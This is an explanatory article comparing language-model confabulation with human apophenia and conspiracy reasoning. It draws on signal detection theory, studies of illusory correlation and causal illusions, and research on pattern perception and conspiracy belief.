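# Language model confabulation compared with human apophenia and conspiracy reasoning

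## What are apophenia, conspiracy reasoning and model confabulation?

Apophenia is the tendency to see meaningful connections between unrelated things. A mild example is a roulette player who sees a system in the last fifty spins of a fair wheel. Conspiracy reasoning attributes events to a hidden, coordinated plot without sufficient evidence, as when people infer from a handful of anomalies that the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001. Model confabulation is a false or baseless statement that a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) makes without signalling doubt. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of a model that is asked the same question repeatedly about the molecular target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, and sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

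Apophenia, conspiracy reasoning and model confabulation all produce confident accounts that go beyond the evidence, and this resemblance has led psychiatrists, psychologists and computer scientists to ask whether people and models go wrong in the same way. One difference is that apophenia and conspiracy reasoning concern relations between things, while the best-known model confabulations are errors about single facts. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating hallucination as a matter of whether individual claims are true and illusory pattern perception, the measurable form of apophenia, as a matter of the relation an observer infers among them. For example, a model can summarise a hundred patient records without error and still wrongly report that the drug helped.

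### Apophenia since 1958

The psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the German word *Apophänie* in a 1958 monograph on the beginnings of schizophrenia. It meant an "unmotivated seeing of connections" accompanied by a specific feeling of abnormal meaningfulness. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* describes his stages. In the "trema", named after an actor's tension before going on stage, the patient feels that something is about to happen. Gradually, everything seems to refer to the patient. In the apophany itself, the delusional meaning arrives as a revelation and relieves the dread. Conrad distinguished this from hallucination, since the patient perceives what is really there but reads too much into it.

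Later writers extended the term to healthy people. *The neuromodulator of exploration*, a 2013 theory of dopamine's role in personality, treats apophenia as a trait that varies across the general population, and notes that people who score high on it more often find meaningful patterns in noisy or random pictures. This broader meaning makes a comparison with language models possible, because anyone can show a model random data and count the patterns it reports, while nobody knows how to test it for the feeling of revelation that Conrad described.

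### Conspiracy theories and conspiracy reasoning

Scholars disagree about what counts as a conspiracy theory. Cassam's *Conspiracy Theories* (2023) contrasts neutral definitions with critical ones. Neutral definitions cover any explanation that cites a conspiracy as a salient cause, including the standard history of the Gunpowder Plot of 1605 and the official finding that al-Qaeda planned the September 11 attacks. Critical definitions add further conditions. The philosopher Brian Keeley's version covers theories that contradict an official account, assume nefarious aims and well-guarded secrets, rely on stray data that the official account leaves unexplained, and connect seemingly unrelated events.

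Most academics prefer the neutral definitions. Nefes, Martínez Escobar and González-Albo (2026), in *How conspiracy theories are defined*, coded 107 published definitions and found intention in 84% of them, a coalition of plotters in 75% and secrecy in 72%. Only 9% included poor evidence or faulty reasoning. "Conspiracy reasoning" is therefore narrower than the usual academic sense of "conspiracy theory", because it requires a faulty inference from the evidence to the plot. Somebody who guesses at a plot from coincidences is using conspiracy reasoning even if the guess turns out to be right, while two reporters who prove the same plot from documents and an inside source are not. Conspiracy reasoning shares with apophenia the tying together of events that Keeley describes, and adds hidden agents and their intentions.

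### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"?

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that the term doesn't suit language models, which have no sensory experiences and so cannot mistake them for real ones. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical name for false memories or accounts that a patient gives sincerely, usually after brain damage. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, collect further reasons to prefer the word: it is less stigmatizing for people with mental illness, it doesn't imply malice, and people with healthy memories also fill gaps in much the same way. NIST, the US standards agency, adopted the term in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) for false content that a system presents confidently. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing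 Carefully*, was still arguing that "hallucination" wrongly describes the error as one of perception.

The term "confabulation" also has critics. One, quoted in *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, objects that it animates the machine by implying goals and aims. Defenders can reply that the clinical definition excludes any intent to deceive, but a definition only needs to exclude that intent if the speaker could have had it. Others want to drop psychiatric terms altogether. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* proposes "bullshitting" because nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the model to a schoolchild who guesses C on a multiple-choice test when he does not know the answer.

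Researchers define "confabulation" in different ways. The semantic entropy paper reserves the word for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it for nearly the opposite. They put each question to a model in many equivalent phrasings, with different instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". They call it a confabulation only if every version produces a wrong answer with no expression of doubt. The sotorasib answer, which is right on some runs and wrong on others, is therefore a confabulation under the first definition but would not be under the second.

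The same group audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. A reported "hallucination rate" may therefore include answers that the model marked as uncertain. The broad sense of model confabulation includes both arbitrary and persistent errors but excludes answers marked as uncertain.

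### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous corpus, and at each position the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The program tries to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Tokens from true and false sentences are weighted equally.

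To produce text, the program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, points out that the model always continues genuine text during pretraining but continues its own output in use, so an early mistake can lead to more.

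After pretraining alone, a language model may well respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on example dialogues, then have it produce many answers to the same requests. Human raters or automatic graders score these answers, and training makes the kinds that scored well more likely. When the scores come from people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The scores can also encourage or discourage abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer or replies "I don't know". Many current assistants also search the web and write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so not every statement comes directly from the model's parameters.

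### Sensitivity and criterion

An observer can report too many patterns for two different reasons, and psychologists use signal detection theory to separate them. In *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, Müller and Hartmann (2023) showed 723 people grey, noisy pictures, some of which were pure noise. They asked half of the participants whether each picture contained a face, and the other half whether it contained a house. Answering "yes" to a real face is a hit, and answering "yes" to pure noise is a false alarm. The experimenters discarded two of the noise pictures because chance had produced something like a face in them.

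Suppose that a single number measures how much evidence of a face the observer gets from each picture. For noise, the numbers follow a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For real faces, the curve has the same spread but is centred at 1. The curves overlap, so no rule can get every picture right. The observer has to pick a criterion and answer "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it. With the criterion at 0.5, the observer says "yes" to 69% of the faces (hits) and 31% of the noise pictures (false alarms). Lowering the criterion to 0 raises hits to 84% and false alarms to 50%.

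The observer's eyesight has not changed, and sensitivity, written d′, is 1 in both cases. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Researchers calculate it from the answers as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Müller and Hartmann measure the criterion from the midpoint between the curves, as c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], which gives 0 for the stricter observer and −0.5 for the laxer one. The last row of the table adds an observer who is worse at telling faces from noise.

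| Observer | Centre of face curve | Criterion | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Quick to say yes | 1 | 0 | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Less able to tell | 0.5 | 0.25 | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |

Both of the lower rows show more false alarms than the neutral observer, and only the hit rate distinguishes the two problems. How many errors a lax criterion adds also depends on how common real patterns are. If ten pictures in a hundred contain a face, the neutral observer finds about seven of them and reports 28 faces that are not there. The observer who is quick to say yes finds about eight and reports 45 faces that are not there.

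The scheme applies to a model's answers if answering counts as "yes" and abstaining as "no". Developers can reduce confabulation by making the model abstain more often, which also loses some correct answers. They can also reduce it by improving how well the model's internal evidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which need not lose any. A falling error rate alone does not show which of these changes has happened.

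### What "the same mechanism" could mean

The vision scientist David Marr argued that an information-processing system needs to be explained at three levels: what problem it solves and why, what steps it uses to solve it, and what physical parts carry out those steps. A pocket calculator and a child adding on paper solve the same problem, but the calculator works in binary while the child carries tens, and they use different physical parts.

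The levels give three senses in which people and models might share a mechanism for error. They might face *the same problem and pressures*, such as having to fill gaps in incomplete evidence when guessing is penalized less than staying silent. They might go through *the same processing steps*, such as generating a candidate answer and then failing to check it. The third sense, having *the same physical parts*, does not apply, because brains are living tissue and models are arithmetic run on chips.

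de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, show how easily a comparison slides between the levels, and how to stop it. Some theories hold that dopamine tunes how readily the brain takes noise for signal. Temperature in a language model likewise trades variety against the risk of error. De Boer and colleagues call this analogy functional and not mechanistic, because temperature is one number while dopamine acts through several types of receptor, with different effects in different brain regions.

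Researchers can also test for a shared mechanism by checking whether the same intervention works on people and models *for the same reason*. Suppose that an instruction to weigh the evidence carefully lowers false alarms in both. If people's hits hold steady while the model's hits fall along with its false alarms, people have become better at telling patterns from noise, but the model has only become less likely to answer. The drop in false alarms would then be poor evidence of a shared mechanism.

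### Who sees a close parallel, and who denies it

Part of the public disagreement comes from people answering different versions of the question. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a talk that confabulations "are exactly what people do". Marcus transcribes and disputes the remark in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*. Barros argues that brains and language models face the same problem because both predict from incomplete data, and that any system that does so will sometimes produce confident falsehoods. He supports this with theory and a literature review, not experiments.

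Scott Blain, who studies apophenia with behavioural tasks and brain imaging, argues in *From human apophenia research to AI hallucination mitigation* that apophenia "closely parallels" AI hallucination. He traces the trade-off between creativity and accuracy in people to a balance between brain networks that generate ideas and networks that verify them, and suggests that a similar interplay may lie behind confabulation in models. The hypothesis is reasonable, but there is very little evidence for it so far. For models, Blain refers to work in progress without reporting any results from it, and his own trial of a checking prompt covered seven cases.

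Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, takes the opposite view in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026). He and his colleagues had 50 people and six language models rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached similar verdicts to people, but their justifications drew on patterns in language, while people's drew on outside facts, earlier events and experience. He argues that models correlate rather than judge, and that they cannot detect their own hallucinations because nothing inside them represents truth. He uses "epistemia" for the situation in which an observer can no longer tell simulated knowledge from real knowledge.

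The experiment supports the claim about justifications better than the claim about truth. A written justification is weak evidence of how a judgement was reached, in people as much as in models, and a rating task cannot show what a model represents internally. De Boer and colleagues take an intermediate position. They find that people and models are alike in their observable behaviour, since both fill gaps and seek coherence, but call the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different. They still describe both brains and models as systems that infer under uncertainty.

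Quattrociocchi's warning about observers does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for a closely related habit, in which people perceive a mind behind fluent text much as they see a face in a cloud. Apophenia can distort anyone's judgment of how humanlike a model's errors are.

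## Why do people see patterns in random events?

Random sequences contain more apparent order than most people expect. Ten tosses of a fair coin include a run of at least four heads or four tails 46% of the time. In *Connecting the dots* (2017), van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio asked 264 Americans to rate sets of ten tosses from 1 (completely random) to 7 (completely determined). The first set was HTHHHHHHTH, which has six heads in a row and reads the same backwards, although it came from a random-number website. The average rating was 2.8, but ratings differed a good deal from person to person, and people who saw more order also tended to believe more conspiracy theories.

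Researchers can misjudge randomness too. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky reported in 1985 that basketball fans and players believed in a "hot hand", while the players' actual hits and misses looked like chance. Miller and Sanjurjo showed in 2018 that the usual calculation is biased against finding streaks. If someone tosses a fair coin three times, notes what share of the tosses following a head are also heads, and averages that share over many such trios, the result is 5/12, not 1/2. A player whose record looks random on this calculation may therefore be streaky, and the fans and players were probably at least partly right.

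Misjudging streaks is only part of the problem, because people also see links between two different things, such as a pill and a recovery.

### Illusory correlation

The psychologist Loren Chapman introduced the term "illusory correlation" in 1967. He showed people pairs of words, with *bacon*, *lion*, *blossoms* or *boat* on the left and *eggs*, *tiger* or *notebook* on the right. Every left-hand word appeared equally often with every right-hand word, so *bacon* came with *eggs* a third of the time. Participants estimated 47% because they already associated the two words. They also overestimated how often *blossoms* came with *notebook*, which have little to do with each other, because these were the longest words in the lists and stood out.

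David Hamilton and Robert Gifford argued in 1976 that the second effect could produce a stereotype without any earlier prejudice. Their participants read 39 statements about members of two unnamed groups. Group A had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and group B had 9 good and 4 bad, so 69% of the acts were good in both. Participants still attributed about half of the bad acts to group B, which had committed a third of them. When good acts were the rare kind, participants attributed too many of those to group B. The result has held up reasonably well. In *The moral foundations of illusory correlation*, participants again rated the smaller group less favourably and thought a higher percentage of its acts were bad, although both effects were modest (r = 0.22 and 0.26).

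Hamilton and Gifford argue that a bad act by a member of the smaller group is easier to remember because both bad acts and members of that group are rare. *The effect of shared distinctiveness on source memory* describes how people then judge how often something happened by how easily examples come to mind, which makes the combination seem more frequent than it was.

The same result can arise without any special memory for rare events. Suppose a cautious learner starts out neutral about both groups, as if they had already seen five good and five bad acts from each. After reading the statements, the learner estimates that 23 of 36 acts by group A are good (64%) and 14 of 23 by group B (61%). The learner prefers group A only because there was more evidence about it to move them away from neutral. If this is the whole explanation, the preference should fade as evidence accumulates. *Persistence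 of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* describes two earlier experiments that tested this. In one, the illusion appeared early and then vanished, but in the other it survived even longer training. Participants gave ratings every few trials in the first experiment and only at the end in the second, which might account for the difference.

### Pseudocontingency

In 2004, Klaus Fiedler and Peter Freytag described another way people come to see patterns, which they called a pseudocontingency. People notice how common each of two things is and infer a link between them, without using information about how often the two occur together. If most patients on a ward took a pill and most patients on the ward recovered, people may conclude that the pill helped.

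The conclusion doesn't follow. In the made-up ward below, 80 of 100 patients took the pill and 80 of 100 recovered, but those who took the pill recovered less often than those who didn't.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Did not take it | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Pseudocontingency is another possible explanation for Hamilton and Gifford's result. Most statements concerned group A and most acts were good, so participants might have matched the common group with the common kind of act, and the rare group with the rare kind. They could have done this without remembering any particular bad act by group B. This explanation suggests that showing people the complete records may not prevent the error if they still remember only how common each group and each kind of act was.

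### The illusion of causality

In a null contingency, an outcome is equally likely with and without the supposed cause. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, give this example before adapting the task for language models:

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Did not take it | 40 | 60 | 40% |

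The standard measure of contingency, ΔP, is the recovery rate with the pill minus the recovery rate without it. Here it is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, so the records are no evidence that the pill works. In the usual experiment, participants see 20 to 100 patients one at a time and learn whether each one took the pill and recovered. They then rate the pill from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). Researchers treat any rating above 0 as a sign of the illusion, which is a strict standard because a participant who is unsure can only err upwards.

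A common explanation is that people give too much weight to the top left cell, where the pill and recovery occur together. The 40 people who recovered without the pill matter just as much but are less striking, and a patient who takes a pill and feels better never sees what would have happened without it. If this explanation is right, the illusion should grow when recovery is common. If 80% of both groups recover, ΔP is still 0, but there are 80 apparent successes instead of 40.

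In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, participants tried to control a light bulb and then rated how much control they had. They gave higher ratings when the bulb lit up more often. In the second of the two experiments, how often it lit up explained about half of the variance in ratings left over after accounting for the other factors in the analysis.

Some of these judgments may be more reasonable than they seem. If a pill does nothing and everyone has a 40% chance of recovery, a trial with ten patients in each group will still show a difference of at least 20 percentage points about half the time. With a hundred patients in each group, this happens in only about one in 200 trials. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* found that participants often claimed control over events they did not influence, but their claims followed chance correlations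 between their actions and the outcomes. Simulated observers who were sensitive to those correlations, and had no other bias, showed the same illusion.

This explanation works best when chance generates the events. In many null-contingency tasks, though, the experimenter fixes the totals so that ΔP is exactly 0 by the end. An early run of lucky recoveries could still mislead participants, but later patients should correct the impression. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* found that the illusion can persist through a long series of patients. Sensitivity to accidental correlations therefore probably explains only part of the illusion.

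### Loss of control

Another theory is that people are motivated to see patterns. They dislike feeling that they have no control over events, and seeing a pattern makes the world seem predictable again. *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reports six experiments that tested this theory and became the standard evidence for it.

In one experiment by Whitson and Galinsky, 36 people tried to identify a concept. Some received random feedback unrelated to their answers, which was meant to make them feel a loss of control, and the rest received no feedback. Everyone then looked at 24 grainy pictures. Half contained a faint object, and the experimenters had digitally removed the object from the other 12. People who had received random feedback reported seeing objects in an average of 5.2 of those 12 pictures, compared with 3.5 in the other group. The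 difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.09). When the pictures did contain an object, both groups saw something in an average of 11.4 out of 12, which left almost no room for improvement. Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged that the experiment therefore could not establish whether loss of control also helps people detect real patterns.

Another experiment borrowed Hamilton and Gifford's design. Participants read 16 positive and 8 negative statements about company A, and 8 positive and 4 negative statements about company B. Those who had first read that the stock market was volatile recalled an average of 5.0 negative statements about company B, while those who had read that it was stable recalled 3.9, close to the actual four. In the volatile-market group, 25% chose to invest in company B, compared with 58% in the stable-market group. Whether the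 market news manipulated participants' sense of personal control is debatable, because news of a volatile market also gives investors an ordinary reason to dwell on bad news.

In the final experiment, some participants recalled a time when they had lacked control, and some of those participants then completed a questionnaire about a value important to them. Those who completed the questionnaire reported an average of 3.2 imaginary objects, compared with 5.4 for those who did not. Their average was close to the 3.5 reported by people who had not recalled anything. Whitson and Galinsky took this as evidence that distress causes the effect, because reflecting on one's values relieves distress.

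The original evidence is weak. The samples were small, and the p-values for the main comparisons all lie between 0.02 and 0.09. If the effect were real and the experiments good at detecting it, some of those values should have been much smaller. A cluster around 0.05 is more typical of a literature in which researchers don't report unsuccessful attempts.

The theory still had support in 2015, when *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* combined 55 results and found that reduced control had a moderate average effect on the preference for structure (r = 0.25). *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reported seven experiments in which manipulating people's sense of control had no detectable effect on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs or the tendency to sense a purposeful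 agent. Their Bayesian analysis gave positive support to the hypothesis of no effect. When they repeated a then-recent meta-analysis, they found strong evidence of publication bias and a relatively small effect.

Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, ran six more online experiments and found no effect. In the first, they used Whitson and Galinsky's instructions for recalling a loss of control almost word for word. The 79 people who recalled such an event felt less in control afterwards, but their average score on a seven-point scale of conspiracy thinking was 3.66, slightly lower than the 3.99 average of the 108 people who had described last night's dinner. A meta-analysis by Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, found an overall effect of d = −0.05, which is indistinguishable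 from zero.

Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that the failed experiments may have manipulated the wrong thing. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* (Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of the failed replications changed either the manipulation or the outcome. It also found that asking people to recall a loss of control changes much else, including how emotional the memory is. About a third of the memories in the low-control condition described active attempts to deal with the situation. But this reply also undermines the original results, which relied on the same kinds of memory. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018) reports a direct replication of a related effect, that losing control strengthens belief in a controlling God, and did not find the effect in 829 people.

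In the first experiment by Stojanov and colleagues, people who generally felt less in control of their lives still scored higher on conspiracy thinking (r = −0.24 between control and conspiracy thinking). Feeling powerless over years might contribute to conspiracy thinking in ways that five minutes of writing cannot reproduce, or believing in powerful plotters might make people feel powerless. The experiments give little support to the popular claim that a passing loss of control makes people see patterns.

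### When false alarms are cheap

A person who often raises false alarms might still be following a good policy. Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle developed this idea in their work on error management, the theory that evolution favours whichever mistakes do less harm. Running from a rustle in the grass wastes a little energy if it was only the wind, but ignoring a predator can be fatal.

Suppose that missing a real pattern does 10 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, and let *p* be the chance that the pattern is real. The expected harm is 10*p* from ignoring the pattern and 1 − *p* from acting on it. Acting does less expected harm when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* exceeds 1/11 (about 9%). Somebody who acts on patterns that have a 10% chance of being real will be wrong nine times out of ten, but will suffer less harm on average than somebody who ignores them.

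In the bell-curve model of signal detection theory, this lowers the criterion, the level of evidence above which an observer should say "yes, there is a pattern." If an observer has a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and 10 events in 100 contain a real pattern, the criterion is 2.70 when the goal is to make as few errors as possible, but 0.39 when the goal is to limit the harm from errors.

| Aim | Criterion | Real patterns found, of 10 | False alarms, of 90 | Total errors | Total cost |
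|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 2.70 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 96 |
| Lowest cost | 0.39 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 33.9 | 58 |

The second observer makes more than three times as many errors and pays about 40% less for them.

Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko put the argument into an evolutionary model in 2009. They showed that natural selection can favour frequent false associations if the occasional correct one brings a large enough benefit. They also considered animals that cannot estimate a separate probability for every pair of events. Such an animal may do best by treating a whole class of events alike, and so respond to some that never have any effect. B. F. Skinner's hungry pigeons might be an example. He fed them at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and they increasingly repeated whatever they had been doing when food last arrived, a useless habit that did them little harm.

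The account has two limits. First, it justifies acting as if a pattern were real, but people can do that without believing in the pattern, just as they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. It doesn't explain why a small precaution becomes a conviction. Second, the argument depends entirely on the relative harm of the two errors. If a false alarm does 10 times as much harm as a miss, as it might when accusing a colleague of fraud, the threshold rises to 10/11 and the best policy is to say "no" most of the time. Anyone who uses the account to explain a particular superstition therefore has to estimate these harms independently, because otherwise it can explain any bias after the fact.

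### Strong expectations and weak evidence

On another account, perception itself combines what the senses deliver with what the brain expects, and gives more weight to whichever is more precise (less variable). A simple version of the formula is:

perceived value = *w* × expected value + (1 − *w*) × sensed value

Here *w* is the precision of the expectation divided by the combined precision of the expectation and the senses. Suppose someone expects a tone with a loudness of 10 but there is only silence, which the ears register as 0. If the expectation and the senses are equally precise, *w* is 0.5 and the person hears a tone that isn't there, with a loudness of 5. If the expectation is four times as precise as the senses, *w* is 0.8 and the perceived loudness is 8.

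Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, tested this by teaching people to expect a sound. ("Priors" are expectations held before the evidence arrives.) They recruited four groups: people who heard voices and people who did not, with and without a history of seeking psychiatric treatment. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes the procedure. Participants first took a hearing test, then completed 12 blocks of 30 trials. In each trial, a checkerboard appeared on a screen, often with a faint tone adjusted to their hearing. They pressed a button to indicate whether they had heard the tone, holding it down longer the more confident they were. As the blocks went on, more and more trials had a checkerboard but no tone.

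Participants in every group confidently reported some tones that the experimenters had not played. People who heard voices did so significantly more often, whether or not they had sought treatment. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of belief and perception to the answers, which indicated that voice-hearers gave more weight to their expectations. In brain scans, the imaginary tones coincided with activity in a region that also responds to real sounds. The checkerboard had predicted the tone at first, and participants mistakenly continued to rely on it after it no longer did.

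Fry, Roberts and colleagues (2022) review several objections in *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations*. One is that weak senses would have the same effect as strong expectations. In the formula, cutting the precision of the senses to a quarter also raises *w* to 0.8. Confidence might distinguish the two explanations, since a precise expectation should leave people sure of what they heard, while poor hearing should leave them unsure. The people who reported imaginary tones were more confident, which favours strong expectations. But circular inference, in which the brain mistakes its own prediction for incoming evidence and counts it repeatedly, would also produce high confidence from weak evidence.

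Participants might also have answered "yes" without hearing anything. Somebody who knows that a tone usually follows the checkerboard may press "yes" when in doubt, or may want to give the experimenter the expected answer. Either would lower the criterion for answering "yes" without changing perception. The brain scans make this less likely to be the complete explanation. Fry and colleagues recommend asking participants to distinguish between two kinds of sound instead of asking whether there was one. They also note that earlier attempts to condition hallucinations had very different results, from no effect in one study to at least one hallucination in up to 95% of participants in another.

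Other evidence points towards *weak* expectations in some patients. People normally predict the effects of their own inner speech and so perceive them less strongly. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* describes the theory that voices arise when this prediction fails and inner speech seems to come from outside. It also describes evidence that patients with more severe hallucinations dampen predictable sensations less. The question was still open in 2026, when *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* reviewed conflicting results. Some studies suggest that people prone to hallucinations expect to hear speech in any noise, but respond no more than others to expectations an experimenter teaches them.

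It is also unclear how far the account extends beyond faint tones. If some people relied too heavily on expectations in general, people prone to one illusion should be prone to others. Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023), in *No common factor for illusory percepts*, found no such general tendency, although they found a link between delusional thinking and pareidolia, the habit of seeing faces or objects in meaningless shapes. Chapman's participants could read *bacon* and *eggs* perfectly well, so their expectations must have affected their memory of the words or their estimates of how often the words appeared together. An experiment on barely audible tones provides little evidence about either.

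## How does conspiracy reasoning join unrelated facts into one story?

Some people who reject the official account of the September 11 attacks point out that Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, was on the opposite side of the Pentagon when the plane hit. Others point to windows in the building that stayed intact. Either fact could easily be a coincidence, but conspiracy theorists treat both as signs of one plan.

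If conspiracy reasoning grows out of apophenia, people who see patterns in coin tosses should also believe more conspiracy theories.

### Do people who see patterns in noise believe more conspiracy theories?

Van Prooijen and colleagues tested this in five online studies of Americans, the first of which was the coin-toss study. In the table, η² is the share of the variation in answers that the experimental manipulation accounts for, so 0.03 means 3%.

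| Study | People | What participants did | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 264 | Rated how random the coin tosses looked | Seeing order correlated with belief in well-known conspiracy theories (r = 0.37) and in an invented one about Red Bull (r = 0.44) |
| 2 | 223 | Looked for patterns in the tosses, or read that the tosses were random | Those looking for patterns saw more order (4.0 against 3.3 out of 7, η² = 0.04) but believed no more conspiracy theories |
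| 3 | 214 | Rated the patterns in paintings by Jackson Pollock or Victor Vasarely | Patterns in the Pollocks correlated with belief in well-known theories (r = 0.36); patterns in the Vasarelys did not (r = 0.00) |
| 4 | 401 | Read a blog post by a conspiracy theorist, a believer in the paranormal or a sceptic | Average ratings of order in the coin tosses were 2.7, 2.6 and 2.5 |
| 5 | 228 | Read an article for or against conspiracy theories about the government | Readers of the supportive article saw more connections between world events (4.7 against 4.4 out of 7, η² = 0.03) and believed unrelated theories slightly more (2.6 against 2.4 out of 5, η² = 0.03) |

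The correlations in the first study are fairly large for this kind of research, but the experiments do little to show that seeing patterns causes belief. In the second study, van Prooijen and colleagues report an "indirect effect": the instructions raised pattern ratings, and people with higher pattern ratings believed more. The link between ratings and belief could exist because something else, such as education, affects both. The researchers acknowledge that without a direct effect they cannot draw conclusions about cause. The fifth study suggests that belief leads people to see patterns, but it measured pattern perception by asking participants to rate statements that were already close to conspiracy beliefs, such as "Many things that happen in the world are no coincidence".

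The painting study tested whether conspiracy believers see more patterns of every kind or only illusory ones by comparing Vasarely's regular figures with Pollock's apparently random strokes. The results fit the second possibility, but they also fit the possibility that some participants pick high numbers whatever the question. Their high ratings would stand out for the Pollock paintings, which averaged 2.7 out of 7, but not for the Vasarely paintings, which averaged 5.8. Most participants did not recognise the paintings, and those who claimed more familiarity with them also believed more conspiracy theories (r = 0.38). Van Prooijen and colleagues suggest that believers may overestimate their own knowledge, but a habit of picking high numbers would produce the same correlation.

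Dieguez, Wagner-Egger and Gauvrit found no relationship between conspiracy beliefs and judgments of randomness. Van Prooijen and colleagues reply that the study included some strings that chance would hardly ever produce, such as the same outcome twelve times in a row, so its scores mixed false alarms with correct detections.

Experiments that include both noise and real targets can separate seeing patterns that aren't there from seeing ones that are. Hartmann and Müller (2023), in *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise*, showed 278 students ten grainy pictures, six of which contained no object. Students who reported objects in the empty pictures tended to believe more conspiracy theories about COVID-19 (r = 0.21). Reporting objects in the other four pictures was not linked to these beliefs.

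Müller and Hartmann's larger signal-detection experiment, with 723 people and noisy pictures of faces or houses, gave a less clear result. Participants judged 100 pictures, half of which contained a target, and then another 100, of which either a quarter or three quarters did. They knew the proportion in advance. Believers in the paranormal raised more false alarms overall. One standard deviation more belief raised the odds of a false alarm by about 10%, which would take someone's false alarm rate from 22% to 24%. Conspiracy belief was linked to false alarms only when three quarters of the pictures contained a target. Believers may have become more used than others to answering "yes". That block also had only 25 pictures without a target, so a few extra false alarms would have changed the rate considerably.

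False alarms depended more on how often targets appeared than on people's beliefs. The average rate rose from 15% when a quarter of the pictures contained a target to 26% when three quarters did. However, people with a stronger general tendency to suspect conspiracies were more confident when they reported a target in pure noise, though not when they judged pictures that contained one.

Judging by the squared correlations, pattern perception explains roughly 14% to 19% of the variation in conspiracy belief in the coin-toss study and about 4% in the study with ten grainy pictures. In the largest and best-controlled experiment, the link mostly disappeared. Pictures may be a poor test, since conspiracy theorists connect political events rather than dots on a screen. Still, a few per cent seems a better estimate than 19%. The habit of seeing intentions where there are none may also contribute,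 as *The Conspiratorial Mind* (Bowes, Costello and Tasimi, 2023) describes moderate correlations between this habit and conspiracy belief.

### Why a connected story is so persuasive

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, propose a formal account of what people value in explanations. They start from Bayes' rule, under which the probability of an explanation depends on how probable it was beforehand (its prior) and how probable it makes the evidence. They then divide the second part in two. "Descriptiveness" is how well the explanation predicts each fact by itself. "Co-explanation" is how much more probable it makes the facts together than separate predictions would suggest. In logarithms, the parts add up:

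log P(E | facts) = Σ log P(factᵢ | E) + log [P(all facts | E) / Π P(factᵢ | E)] + log prior(E) + constant

The first term is descriptiveness and the second is co-explanation. The prior includes simplicity because, before we see any evidence, an explanation that needs many separate assumptions is less likely to be true.

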